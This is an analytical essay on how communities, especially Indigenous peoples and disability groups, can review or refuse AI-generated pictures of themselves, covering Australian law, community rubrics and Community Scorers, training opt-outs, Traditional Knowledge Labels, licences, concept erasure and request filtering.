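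Courts have given communities a little help. The Pitjantjatjara men who stopped Charles Mountford's book in 1976 relied on the law of confidence, which does not cover pictures of something public. A 1998 case was more promising. A textile company had copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist, and a representative of the Ganalbingu people argued that they had rights in the work too. The Federal Court refused to treat them as its owners, but it held that because the artist had used his people's sacred knowledge with their permission, he owed them a duty not to exploit the painting in ways that broke their law. If he had failed to act against the copyist, they might have been able to do so. Communities can therefore sometimes rely on an artist's copyright, but a generated picture may have no human author and so no copyright.

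Protection under Australia's Racial Discrimination Act doesn't depend on ownership. Section 18C makes it unlawful to do something in public that is reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate people if it is done because of their race. Members of the group can complain without a council's approval, as nine Aboriginal people did in a case over newspaper articles that they won in 2011. The Act exempts artistic works and fair comment made reasonably and in good faith. It might cover a contemptuous AI-generated caricature, but a complaint about a friendly AI-generated wildlife presenter would be hard to win.

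The government has been preparing a separate law on ICIP, and Okely reports that it set up a First Nations expert working group for it. Until Parliament passes such a law, a community that objects to a generated picture has to rely on rules written for other purposes. The international treaty that Okely mentions, which members of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted in 2024, covers patents on inventions that use genetic resources and traditional knowledge, not images.

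The joint select committee on artificial intelligence, which was due to report by 30 November 2026, could have recommended more. Federal parliament set it up in August, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), and the committee asked the government in an early letter to review copyright settings. Its co-chair, Jonno Duniam, said copyright holders needed control over how others use their material, as well as compensation.

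The committee tabled its final report early, on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Bansal (2026) reports that Recommendation 31 calls for an "easier and fairer" way for creators and other rights holders to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia on their work, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Other recommendations call for openness about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. Bansal and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* both note that none of this is law, and Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027. The committee left open how payment would work.

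APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), a statement from the body that collects royalties for Australian songwriters, welcomed a finding that creators must keep control of their work. Creators can be paid without having that control, however, and a fee does not help a community that wants to keep a ceremony out of a training set. Bansal contrasts the committee's approach with that of Shine Lawyers, which opened an investigation on 20 November into a possible class action against AI developers. Under a payment scheme, training can go ahead if the company pays, whereas a class action would rest on the claim that it should never have happened without consent.

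Communities could also miss out on the fee, because only copyright owners are paid and a design older than copyright law has no copyright owner. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are also less likely to hold the rights that do exist. Parliament's earlier inquiry reported that firms with at least half Indigenous leadership were 30–40% less likely than others to hold intellectual property. Protection against AI-generated likenesses would help Aboriginal people whose own likeness is copied, but it would cover Jarren only if the drafters extended it to invented people.

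If Parliament included ICIP in a payment scheme, it would have to decide whom to pay. For an image of a Wandjina, the obvious payees are the three clan groups that share the ancestral spirit. But a generated "Aboriginal man in the outback" has a face that a model assembled from photographs of hundreds of peoples, so there would be no particular community to pay.

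## Whether community review can be automated

Even a council with an undisputed right to judge pictures of its people needs time to look at them. Janke's seven days for comments on a rough cut suit a film, but people expect an image generator to produce a picture within seconds. Researchers have therefore tried to record a community's judgment once and have software apply it to every later picture. Handing more of the judging to software lets them cover more pictures, but people from the community then see fewer of them.

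### Review by hand

In 2025 Kiden and colleagues planned to turn a long list of cultural elements, from hairstyles to festivals, into a standard test for image generators. They discussed the list with 34 people in three online workshops, where experts in cultural studies persuaded them to drop the plan, arguing that only the community could judge whether a picture of it was right. Other participants found the pictures "kind of off" but couldn't explain why, and a checklist would miss that reaction.

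The researchers wrote a procedure for human evaluators instead. Each evaluator writes a short statement of who they are, including their age and culture. The group agrees on the prompts, and before seeing any pictures, everyone writes down what a good one should and should not contain. They then generate at least three pictures for each prompt, since a single one could be a fluke. They rate each picture for realism, stereotypes, demeaning content and the feelings it provokes. Finally, they compare ratings and discuss the differences.

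The team tried this with Google's Gemini on eight countries that team members came from. They ran 13 prompts three times each for every country, producing 39 pictures per country and 312 in all. A researcher from each country, usually with two other people from there, rated its pictures. The raters saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning.

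Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Averaged over all questions, alpha was 0.53 for the Pakistani group and 0.42 for the Irish group, but 0.01 for the South Korean group and −0.06 for the Nigerian group. The Pakistani and Irish groups each consisted of women of similar ages. In the Nigerian group, two men saw nothing demeaning in a picture of "a person in Nigeria", but the only woman, who was also the only member still living there, found it demeaning.

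The Swiss raters all agreed that every picture of Switzerland was stereotyped and none was demeaning, because Switzerland promotes itself to tourists in much the same way. They disagreed about whether the pictures made sense. The only Swiss German rater noticed that Gemini had dressed people in Bavarian lederhosen, and the French-speaking Swiss raters did not. Ugandan raters called 60% of the pictures of Uganda demeaning, partly because Gemini generated village scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

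Three people are too few to establish what Nigerians think, but their ratings show a risk in automating the judging. A model trained on the average of their ratings might give scores that reflect a view none of them held. Training it on only one person's ratings would make it look consistent but hide the disagreement from users.

### Yes-or-no criteria and an AI judge

A cheaper design asks people from a community for their criteria and has an AI model apply them. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* with 27 people, who took part in hour-long online workshops. Ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille), nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu discussed a drum and a board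 game, and eight from neighbouring Kerala discussed a saree and a racing boat.

The facilitators showed participants generated pictures and real photographs, with spoken descriptions for those who were blind. They asked whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and then which criteria mattered most. The researchers turned the answers into rubrics of roughly five to ten yes-or-no questions per object, and a picture passes only if it meets every criterion. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane.

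Some of the criteria go beyond accuracy. Braille notetakers come with a braille or an ordinary keyboard, and blind participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard because it shows that they read by touch and supports their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. When the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write its own rubric for the same device, the rubric included a display giving visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

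Participants disagreed about a third of the workshop pictures. In writing the rubrics, the researchers left out any criterion that participants strongly disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They concede that this could favour whichever view is already dominant. The finished rubrics, applied by hand, matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the workshop pictures. This is a weak test, because the researchers had written the rubrics from those same verdicts.

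Next, the researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 300 new pictures from five generators, 50 of each object. A team member who had run the workshops marked the same pictures by hand. GPT-4o agreed with the team member on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. But most of the pictures were bad, so rejecting every picture would have matched or beaten GPT-4o's agreement rate for five of the six objects, all but the guide cane. For example, the team member rejected 92% of the braille notetakers, so rejecting all of them would have produced 92% agreement, compared with 82% for GPT-4o.

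The quality of the approved pictures matters most to viewers. By the researchers' figures, only about a quarter of the braille notetaker pictures that GPT-4o approved had also passed a manual check. None of the 50 racing boat pictures passed the manual check, but GPT-4o approved 17% of them. With the Tamil board game, GPT-4o was instead too strict and accepted only 22% of the good pictures.

GPT-4o judged colour well, agreeing with the person 98% of the time on whether a cane was white. It did badly on shape, arrangement and material, agreeing 39% of the time on whether the dots formed valid braille, 43% on the shape of the boat's stern and 46% on the material of the drumhead. Participants had called many of these features important. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably read braille dots better. But better image recognition cannot settle whether red tape belongs on a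 guide cane, because the people who use canes disagree about it.

### How a Community Scorer works

The most automated design is the Community Scorer, an AI model that learns from one person's ratings instead of written rules. It predicts how well a new picture matches a community's "preferred representation", meaning how the community itself wishes to be portrayed. A team from Microsoft Research, the design company Canva and two American universities describes it in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*.

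The team built Scorers with three organisations, one each for Kenyans with vision impairments, Kenyans of short stature, and people with dwarfism in the United States. Each had already made a Community Library, a method that Thieme, Marques and colleagues developed with the organisations in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (2026).

A library contains 400 real photographs of community members, which the organisation chooses and sorts into three to five themes of its own, such as education or employment. Each photograph has a written description of what matters in it and marks on the people and objects that a good picture should include. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges. It began with a workshop of 16 people, visited schools in towns and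 villages, and consulted more than 50 members while producing and reviewing the photographs. The organisations also chose the licences for their libraries (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, *Terms of Care*, 2026).

To build a Scorer, the team draws 100 descriptions from the library, spread evenly over its themes, and adds the region and the marked details. It gives each description to three generators of differing quality, producing 300 pictures. A designated lead from the organisation rates each picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The team had tried asking leads to choose the better of two pictures, but the leads found this hard when, for instance, one picture infantilised a disabled person and the other left out the disability. One of the three communities supplied fewer than 300 ratings, and its Scorer proved unreliable.

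The team then trains Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that accepts pictures and text, on the ratings. The trained model takes a picture and its prompt and gives a score from 1 to 5. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the software adjusts it so that the lead's actual rating becomes more probable. The team trains on about 70% of the ratings and uses the rest to pick the best version of the model. Training takes two to three and a half hours on a single graphics processor, and the organisation's part takes three to four months.

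Rubrics and Scorers can produce opposite ratings of the same picture. Suppose a generator draws a blind Kenyan student among sighted classmates. Her hands are placed correctly on a braille machine, but some of its keys are wrong. The picture would fail a rubric for the machine. The lead of the Kenyan organisation would rate it highly, because the presence of the classmates and the position of the student's hands matter more than the keys. A rubric with enough exceptions might capture this judgment, but the lead can rate the picture without writing any exceptions.

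### How closely the scores follow the ratings

To test the Scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same three leads rated between 90 and 120 of the resulting pictures per community. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the Scorers' ranking of the pictures matched the leads' ranking.

Tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of pictures counts as an agreement if the lead and the Scorer rate the same picture higher, and as a disagreement if they rate different pictures higher. With C agreements and D disagreements, tau = (C − D) / (C + D). Tied ratings need an adjustment. Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if half the pairs agree, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.50 means the Scorer orders about 75 pairs in 100 as the lead does, and a tau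 of 0.22 means about 61.

| Community | Community Scorer | CLIPScore | LLaVAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyans with vision impairments | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Kenyans of short stature | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| People with dwarfism in the US | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

CLIPScore, the common automatic measure that had scored wheelchairs and blindfolds highest in the study by Lichtenberg and colleagues, did little better than chance. LLaVAScore, which uses a general AI model to rate how well a picture fits its prompt, was the strongest competing measure overall.

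The Scorers' lead over LLaVAScore may be luck. The probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance was 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03 for the three communities. Because the team made three comparisons, it counted only values below about 0.017 as significant, and none qualified. The abstract's claim that Scorers align significantly better than other widely used measures is therefore too strong for LLaVAScore. With only about a hundred pictures per community, though, the test could easily have missed a real but modest advantage. The Scorers' advantage over the same Phi-4 model before it was given any of the leads' ratings was much clearer, and was significant in all three communities.

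People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. The Kenyan lead for vision impairments rated some of the pictures again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large differences count more than small ones. The Scorer for the same community reached 0.24 on that scale. In several of the changed ratings, the lead had become stricter after noticing details missed the first time, such as a blindfold. A Scorer trained on the first round would repeat mistakes that the lead later learned to catch.

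Using one lead also removes the disagreement that Kiden and colleagues found between members of the same community. The team argues that each lead speaks with the community's authority (Coyne's third model of rating) because the lead spent months building a consensus before rating anything. The consultation in Kenya was more thorough than most companies would attempt, but the 50 people consulted did not rate the pictures, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same score. Choksi and colleagues report that only two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented.

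### A thousand pictures through the filter

The team also used the Scorers as filters, keeping only pictures that the Scorer rated 4 or 5. They counted a picture as good if the lead had rated it 4 or 5 and bad if the lead had rated it 1 or 2. The Scorers kept 69–90% of the good pictures and 20–50% of the bad ones. Phi-4 without the community's ratings kept 95–100% of the bad ones.

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 generated pictures of blind students, and the lead would call 400 of them bad and 600 good. This assumes that the lead would rate none of them 3 and that the filter works as well as it did in the test. At the best reported rates, the filter keeps 80 bad pictures and 540 good ones, so about 13% of what remains is bad. At the worst, it keeps 200 bad pictures and 414 good ones, so about 33% is bad. The best rates for rejecting bad pictures and for keeping good ones may come from different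 communities' Scorers, so the result for any one community should lie between these extremes.

The filter reduces the share of bad pictures from 40% to somewhere between 13% and 33%. It also discards between 60 and 186 good pictures. A publisher with hundreds left to choose from would hardly notice, but if it withholds a good picture from a blind woman who asked for one of someone like herself cooking dinner, she is worse off than she would be without the filter.

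The test also left out most of the worst pictures. To spare the leads, people with expertise in disability first removed images that showed malformed bodies, omitted the disability, or were insulting, such as one giving a person with dwarfism pointed ears. They were also meant to remove images with blindfolds, but missed a few. The team warns that its Scorers may be unreliable on the kinds of pictures removed, and a deployed filter would have to handle them all the time.

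The team suggests that developers could also use Scorers to tune generators. That is riskier than filtering, because tuning pushes a generator towards whatever the Scorer rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. The score also doesn't measure variety, so a generator that returned the same cheerful blind student in the same classroom every time could score highly. The team accepts that developers would have to measure diversity separately.

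### What it would cost to look at everything

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools alone, or about 430 million a day. The estimate that Kiden and colleagues cite, about 34 million images a day, is out of date.

Suppose one person looks at each picture for 30 seconds, works 40 hours a week without breaks, and earns an assumed wage of $15 an hour. The total leaves out managers, offices and software. Most images show no particular community, so the last row uses a guess that one in a hundred does.

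| Pictures reviewed | Pictures a week | Hours a week | Full-time reviewers | Wages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older estimate, all generators | 238 million | 2 million | 50,000 | $1.5 billion |
| All of OpenAI's | 3 billion | 25 million | 625,000 | $19.5 billion |
| One in a hundred of OpenAI's | 30 million | 250,000 | 6,250 | $195 million |

A large company could afford the last row. The main difficulty would be finding reviewers, because they would have to come from the communities shown. If there are 5,000 communities, 6,250 reviewers is barely more than one each, and that person would have to be available at any hour. Some small communities might not have anyone who wanted the job. Setting pay across countries would also be awkward. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees, about £5, in India.

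A Scorer replaces this daily work with a single effort at the start. According to a *UN Chronicle* article (United Nations, 2026), more than 476 million Indigenous people live in thousands of communities, not counting communities of disabled people, refugees or diasporas. If we again assume 5,000 communities, and a lead works full time for three to four months in each, the total is 1,250 to 1,670 person-years. This is about a quarter of the work the reviewers in the last row would do in a single year, although it leaves out the time of the people the leads consult and the researchers who help them.

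Time is more of an obstacle. If a research team could support 50 communities at a time, 5,000 communities would need 100 rounds of three to four months, or 25 to 33 years. Ten such teams could finish in about three years. Training all 5,000 models would take only about 12,000 hours of computing, or less than a week on a hundred graphics processors. The Scorers would then need updating as generators and communities' views changed. The Yolngu, for example, changed their minds about photographs of the dead within ten years.

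Johnson and colleagues say that their workshop method can't serve thousands of communities. They suggest that an AI model draft each rubric and a few community members check it, with a full workshop only where the draft is badly wrong. For the saree, the draft overlapped substantially with the community's rubric, so this would save time. However, someone checking a draft tends to correct what is in it and may not think of what it leaves out, such as the reason for preferring a braille keyboard.

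### Participation in general-purpose models

Some researchers think there is a more basic problem than cost. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that communities can't meaningfully shape a model meant for nearly every purpose. A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to particular tasks. They examined how developers had invited public input and placed these efforts on a scale from consultation, where people state preferences, to ownership, where people shape the whole process.

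Ordinary rating work amounted only to consultation. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a language model, did slightly better because participants could also propose principles. But the developers kept the principles that most people agreed on and dropped the controversial ones, much as Johnson and colleagues did with the red tape. Participants also had no say over whether Anthropic built or released the model.

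Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. The companies that control the models have little reason to share decisions with people they don't answer to. Communities also know most about their own situations, while a general model isn't built for any particular one. A teacher can say a great deal about an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect above clarity.

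They propose moving participation closer to where people use the models. They imagine a "subfloor" above the general model, made up of shared data, tests and rules for one field and run by charities, unions or local governments. The "surface" above that is a particular tool in a particular place. In their example of software that takes notes during medical appointments, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and look for risks, and each clinic decides with its patients whether to use the software.

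Community Scorers suit this scheme well, and the team cites it. A Kenyan schoolbook publisher could generate pictures, sort them with the Scorer and have the lead review the few dozen chosen for the book. The lead would know what the pictures were for and could object to them. This kind of review wouldn't work for ChatGPT, because nobody knows what the next user will request. It might be a blind cowboy, which is one of the researchers' test prompts. The layers therefore help communities when an organisation adapts a model for a purpose, but do little about the pictures that individual users request from the general product.

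The Scorers also weaken part of Suresh and colleagues' argument, which treats universality as an inherent obstacle. A deployer can attach many small local Scorers to one general generator, and 300 ratings from one Kenyan lead are enough to change which pictures get through. The deployer would still have to know which Scorer to use. A request for "a blind woman" names no country, and a picture of a blind Hopi woman might concern two communities with different wishes. Those problems are difficult, but engineers can work on them. A better Scorer would not make a company more willing to share control.

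Suresh and colleagues also list drawbacks of their proposal. Marginalised people may not want to give up their time to govern a technology they never asked for. Spreading responsibility over several layers can make it unclear who is to blame. And a company can fund an organisation on the subfloor and then cite it as proof that the company listens, just as it can with a panel of raters.

### Whether a score is still review

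If Jean Rouch had skipped the screening for the hippopotamus hunters and trained a model on their ratings of his earlier films, the model would probably have passed the music they objected to, unless some of those films also had music over a hunt. A Scorer can repeat only the kinds of objection already in the lead's ratings, and it can't give the reasons for them. Rouch learned something about hunting from the screening that a rating of 2 would not have taught him.

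Still, a community that relies on a Scorer may really be reviewing the pictures. A gallery owner who tells an assistant which paintings to turn away still makes the decision, provided that she can see what the assistant accepts, change the instructions and dismiss the assistant. If a community has the same control over its Scorer, and the deployer has to act on the scores, the Scorer carries out the community's judgment. At present it does so badly, letting through between a fifth and a half of the pictures that the lead would reject, but human assistants make mistakes too.

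The three organisations had limited control. They chose the themes and photographs and their leads did the rating, so they decided far more than raters usually do. But the filter was a simulation, and the generators' makers had not promised to follow it. The researchers also chose the cut-off score of 4, which determines how many good pictures are lost to stop a bad one. Each community should make that choice for itself, because one that fears ridicule would set the cut-off high, while one that hardly ever appears in pictures might prefer to accept some bad ones.

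A score can be useful, since a newspaper could embarrass a company by publishing a low one, but it doesn't give a community power over the outcome. A company that knows its generator scores 2 out of 5 with blind Kenyans and releases it anyway has not submitted to community review. The article in the *UN Chronicle* calls for Indigenous people to go beyond the role of "validators" and sit on the bodies that set standards and decide which kinds of AI are acceptable. A Scorer on its own keeps them in the role of validators, without requiring them to be present.

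People could do the reviewing themselves if they judged each new version of a generator instead of each picture. Before a release, the deployer could generate pictures from a list of prompts that the community had written, and the lead could look at a random sample of 400. At 30 seconds each, that takes about three hours and twenty minutes, and it is enough to estimate the share of bad pictures to within about five percentage points. For 5,000 communities, each release would take roughly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. Checking even one in a hundred of OpenAI's pictures would take 6,250 years of work every year. Because the lead would see the pictures, they could also raise an objection that no earlier rating contained.

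Reviewing a sample before release would catch a generator that routinely shows blind people wearing blindfolds. The deployer would still need a filter to catch a cruel picture made by a single user. Companies would not readily agree to this review, because one community's lead could delay a product with hundreds of millions of users. They might accept letting a community that rejects the sample hold back only pictures of itself while the rest of the release goes ahead.

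## Whether a generator can honour a community's refusal

A community that rejects a sample of pictures before a release will want the deployer to hold back pictures of that community, or at least of whatever it objected to. A willing company could act on the training data, the trained model, users' requests or the finished pictures, and others could act at publication. The difficulty depends greatly on the breadth of the refusal, which can range from a single ceremony with its own name, about the easiest thing to keep out of a generator, to "any picture of us", which is close to the hardest.

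### Opt-outs from training

The most thorough refusal would keep a developer from collecting the pictures at all. European Union law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible web pages for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use in a form software can read. Rightholders usually do this with a line in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should not access.

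For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) used software to visit about 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found an opt-out from AI training on 45,837 of them, or 1.3%. National rates ran from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Much of the difference came from platforms that write the opt-out into their customers' files unless a customer removes it. These defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Where owners had to switch the opt-out on themselves, no more than 2.1% of any vendor's sites had one. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent".

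The lists undercount opt-outs, because they came from a web crawler that some sites block. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of reachable sites opted out, and files written for a single site were the most common source. Overall, though, few people use the right to opt out unless somebody sets it up for them.

The larger problem for a community is that each website's owner sets the opt-out signal. Photographs of a ceremony may be on a tourist's blog, in a newspaper's archive and in a museum's catalogue, and the community cannot edit any of those sites. The community might do better to persuade one company that makes catalogue software for museums to make opting out the default.

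Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, explain why opt-outs often fail even for an artist who tries hard. Nobody can find every copy of a work or opt out of every AI system, and opting out after training does not change the trained model. Developers can also train a new model on pictures from an old one, and then nobody can trace the original photographers. Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a great deal of music and would gain from stricter permission rules, but their practical points are sound. They cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a public training collection.

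### Labels and licences that communities write

Communities often don't own the copyright in pictures of themselves, and Traditional Knowledge Labels are designed for that situation. Local Contexts, a non-profit incorporated in the Navajo Nation, runs an online hub where a community can choose labels, rewrite their text and attach them to records in museums and archives. Only a community account can apply a label, and the community doesn't need government recognition. Each label has an identifier that software can read.

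The labels cover many of the restrictions that communities ask for. Some mark material as secret or sacred. Local Contexts' *TK Community Use Only* is for material that should circulate only among members, and Oregon Digital's *Local Contexts* describes a label for material that usually only the community's women should see.

Local Contexts calls its Traditional Knowledge Labels "extra-legal". In the template text of its *TK Secret / Sacred (TK SS)*, a community asks readers "to think about whether you should be using this material". Someone who considers this and still uses the material has broken no law. Local Contexts' *Traditional Knowledge Labels* describes the labels as an "educative and informational strategy", which seems right.

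A developer could honour the labels with little effort by dropping every picture whose record has the secret label. But it would have to check for the label before an AI model rewrote the caption, and it would miss unlabelled copies of the photograph, such as one on a fan page. Work on keeping the labels attached to the data is at an early stage. Ocean Networks Canada is building them into its archive's metadata and, according to *Empowering Indigenous Communities in Data Governance Through Local Contexts*, is starting with its own data and a "mock community".

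A community protects its material better by keeping control of it than by labelling it. Te Hiku Media, whose head criticised Bush Legend, has about thirty years of Māori-language recordings. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) explains that the company bases its licence on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and regards itself as the recordings' caretaker, not their owner. The company doesn't release them openly, judges each request for access by Māori custom, and returns any benefit to the people the recordings came from. It argues that open release would mostly help others, because most Māori lack the resources to build on open technology. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) adds that the licence prohibits discrimination, surveillance and tracking, and that the company trained its models only on material contributed with consent.

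The licence works because Te Hiku Media has the recordings and can refuse to share them. The licence can't stop anyone from using Māori speech found elsewhere. The company's head told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation release a speech model using the language. Mathieson (2026) reports in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that other Māori groups are building their own storage. This protects only the material they put into it and would not cover, for example, a photograph that a visitor took home in 1974.

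Choksi and colleagues helped the leads of the three disability organisations behind the Community Scorers write licences for their photo libraries, to let them share pictures while refusing certain uses. They interviewed each lead for about 90 minutes on how the organisation makes decisions, taught all three about copyright in a joint webinar, and then spent an hour with each on a worksheet. Each lead chose between two Creative Commons licences, one that gives up all rights and another, CC BY-SA, that requires credit and requires anyone who adapts the work to share the result on the same terms. The lead then added permitted uses, bans and a statement of values.

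All three organisations chose CC BY-SA, but their bans differ because of their different histories. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments prohibited altering the photographs, and opposed sharing them on social media, because people had turned pictures of disabled people into memes. The American organisation for people with dwarfism barred pharmaceutical companies because it has long refused to help market treatments to members who don't want to be changed. It also barred use in entertainment such as wrestling and circus acts. The third organisation's licence prohibits surveillance, stigmatising content and attempts to identify the people shown.

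The leads liked the exercise but doubted that its terms had much force. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, would have to watch for misuse. The researchers had no good answer, and say that licences need other safeguards alongside them.

Some organisations' terms also conflict with the standard CC BY-SA licence, which lets anyone alter a work and use it commercially. One organisation forbade alteration and another forbade use by for-profit companies, but a company could say that it relied on the standard text. Creative Commons asks people who change its licences to stop using its name for them. The licence binds only people who use the photographs, so it would not stop the creators Choksi and colleagues mention, who use invented influencers with Down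 syndrome to sell sexual content and never needed anybody's photo library.

### Removing something from a trained model

If a generator has already learned from pictures of a ceremony, its developer can try to remove what it learned. The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) needs only the name of the thing to remove, and no new pictures. The developer keeps one copy of the network frozen and retrains another to steer away from that name.

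At each training step, the frozen copy looks at a noisy picture and makes two estimates of the noise in it, one with the name as its prompt and one with no prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the name pulls the picture. The software then calculates a target that goes the opposite way:

target = estimate without the name − η × (estimate with the name − estimate without it)

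η sets how far the target moves away from the estimate made with the name. Suppose that for one pixel the estimate is 5 without the name and 8 with it, and η is 1. The target is then 5 − 1 × (8 − 5) = 2, and the software adjusts the second copy until it estimates 2 when given the name. The more strongly the original network associated a picture with the name, the less likely that picture becomes.

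The method, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes alongside newer methods, has two versions. One retrains only the layers through which a prompt's words affect the picture, and suits concepts people usually request by name, such as an artist's style. The other retrains the remaining layers, and suits concepts that should not appear however people ask, such as nudity. A community that refuses to have a ceremony shown needs the second, broader version, because anyone can describe a ceremony without naming it.

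Removing a concept from an image generator precisely is hard. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that removing "car" left "red car" intact, while removing "red car" damaged pictures of a red bus. If an initiation ceremony were removed, the generator might similarly still depict it from a slightly longer description and get the same people's weddings wrong. Removing the varieties of a thing one at a time worked better in the study, but for a secret ceremony, the community would have to supply the list of varieties.

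*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that adding reference pictures helps a method cover more than a few phrases, but can also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. This approach would also require pictures of the ceremony, which the community wants nobody to have.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that some methods instead steer the removed name towards a broader category. A user who asks for the ceremony might then get a generic dance. This keeps the real ceremony private but replaces it with an invented one.

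The removal is also unreliable. In 2023 Minh Pham and colleagues recovered supposedly erased concepts from several edited generators by searching for new codes to put in the prompt, without altering the generators. Concept removal is probably worth trying for a well-known sacred design that a generator reproduces too readily, but it's a poor way to protect something a community wants kept secret.

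### Blocked words, classifiers and refusals

A deployer can also refuse certain requests without changing the model. The crudest way is to block a list of words. In 2023 MIT Technology Review reported that Midjourney, in trying to stop pornography, had blocked words such as "placenta" and "fallopian tubes". Blocking the names of peoples would cause similar trouble. The Crow are a people in Montana, but a block on "crow" would mostly stop requests for pictures of the bird. The Guna used to be spelled "Kuna" in English, so a list with only one spelling would miss requests that use the other.

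A language model that reads the whole request can follow a written rule, such as "do not show this people's initiation, but portraits, weddings and daily life are fine". OpenAI already checks requests against its own policy this way. A policy covering thousands of communities would be too long to read for every request, but software could look up only the rules for the people or region mentioned. This seems the most promising tool in this section, because a community can write the rule in ordinary language and change it later.

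Finished pictures are harder to filter. Even an accurate image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, can flag mostly harmless pictures when its target is rare. Suppose that 50 of the roughly 430 million images people make with OpenAI's tools each day show a restricted ceremony, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless picture in a thousand. It would stop 45 pictures correctly and about 430,000 by mistake. The deployer could avoid most of these mistakes by running the classifier only when a request mentions the people or their region, but it would then miss requests that describe the ceremony without saying whose it is. Community Scorers used as filters share this weakness.

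Hutiri and colleagues propose that rights holders state the conditions on which they agree to a use, and that an AI agent check each request against them, with refusal as the default. This is more flexible than a block and suits communities fairly well, since many restrictions concern who is looking and for what purpose. Their worked example is music, and they note that a folk song may have a community as its custodian and no individual owner. However, software can recognise a song in a catalogue much more easily than a ceremony described in a prompt.

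The wording of a refusal also matters. If a Zuni student asks for a picture of a dance and is told that her request "violates our content policy", the company is treating her like someone who asked for pornography. It would be better to tell her that Zuni religious leaders have asked people not to depict the dance. Some communities won't want to draw attention to what they are hiding, so each community should write its own message.

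### What the services protect now

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's generative AI policy forbids impersonating an individual to deceive. Both companies also ban hatred and harassment, which protects groups from abuse. Midjourney's guidelines have gone a little further by banning disrespectful images, though the company decides what counts as disrespectful. None of these rules depends on what a community has asked for, and a careful, friendly picture of a restricted ceremony breaks none of them.

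Individuals have much better controls than communities do. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip to confirm their identity, then chose who could use their likeness. They could later withdraw permission and remove videos that included them. The next month, YouTube began letting creators who verify their identity find AI-generated videos of their faces and request their removal. OpenAI also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, and let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same.

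These controls work because a face belongs to one person, who can prove it is theirs, and because software is good at recognising individual faces. A community could prove who its council is, but software cannot recognise "an Aboriginal face" the way it recognises a particular person's, and a system that tried would be sorting everyone by race.

The comparison with film studios is more encouraging. Sora at first allowed copyrighted characters unless rights holders objected, and users filled the app with Pikachu and other famous characters. Within days, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised rights holders something closer to the opt-in model for faces. So a deployer can block a named thing by default, even when it isn't a real person. Blocking a named ceremony would be a similar technical job. But studios can sue, as Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney a few months earlier, while most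 ceremonies have no owner that copyright law recognises.

In 2020 Parks Australia asked Google to take down user-contributed images from the summit of Uluru, which is sacred to the Anangu and had closed to climbers the year before. Google removed them. This refusal was easy to honour because the images were in one place and had map coordinates, whereas a generator has no stored picture of a ceremony that somebody could delete.

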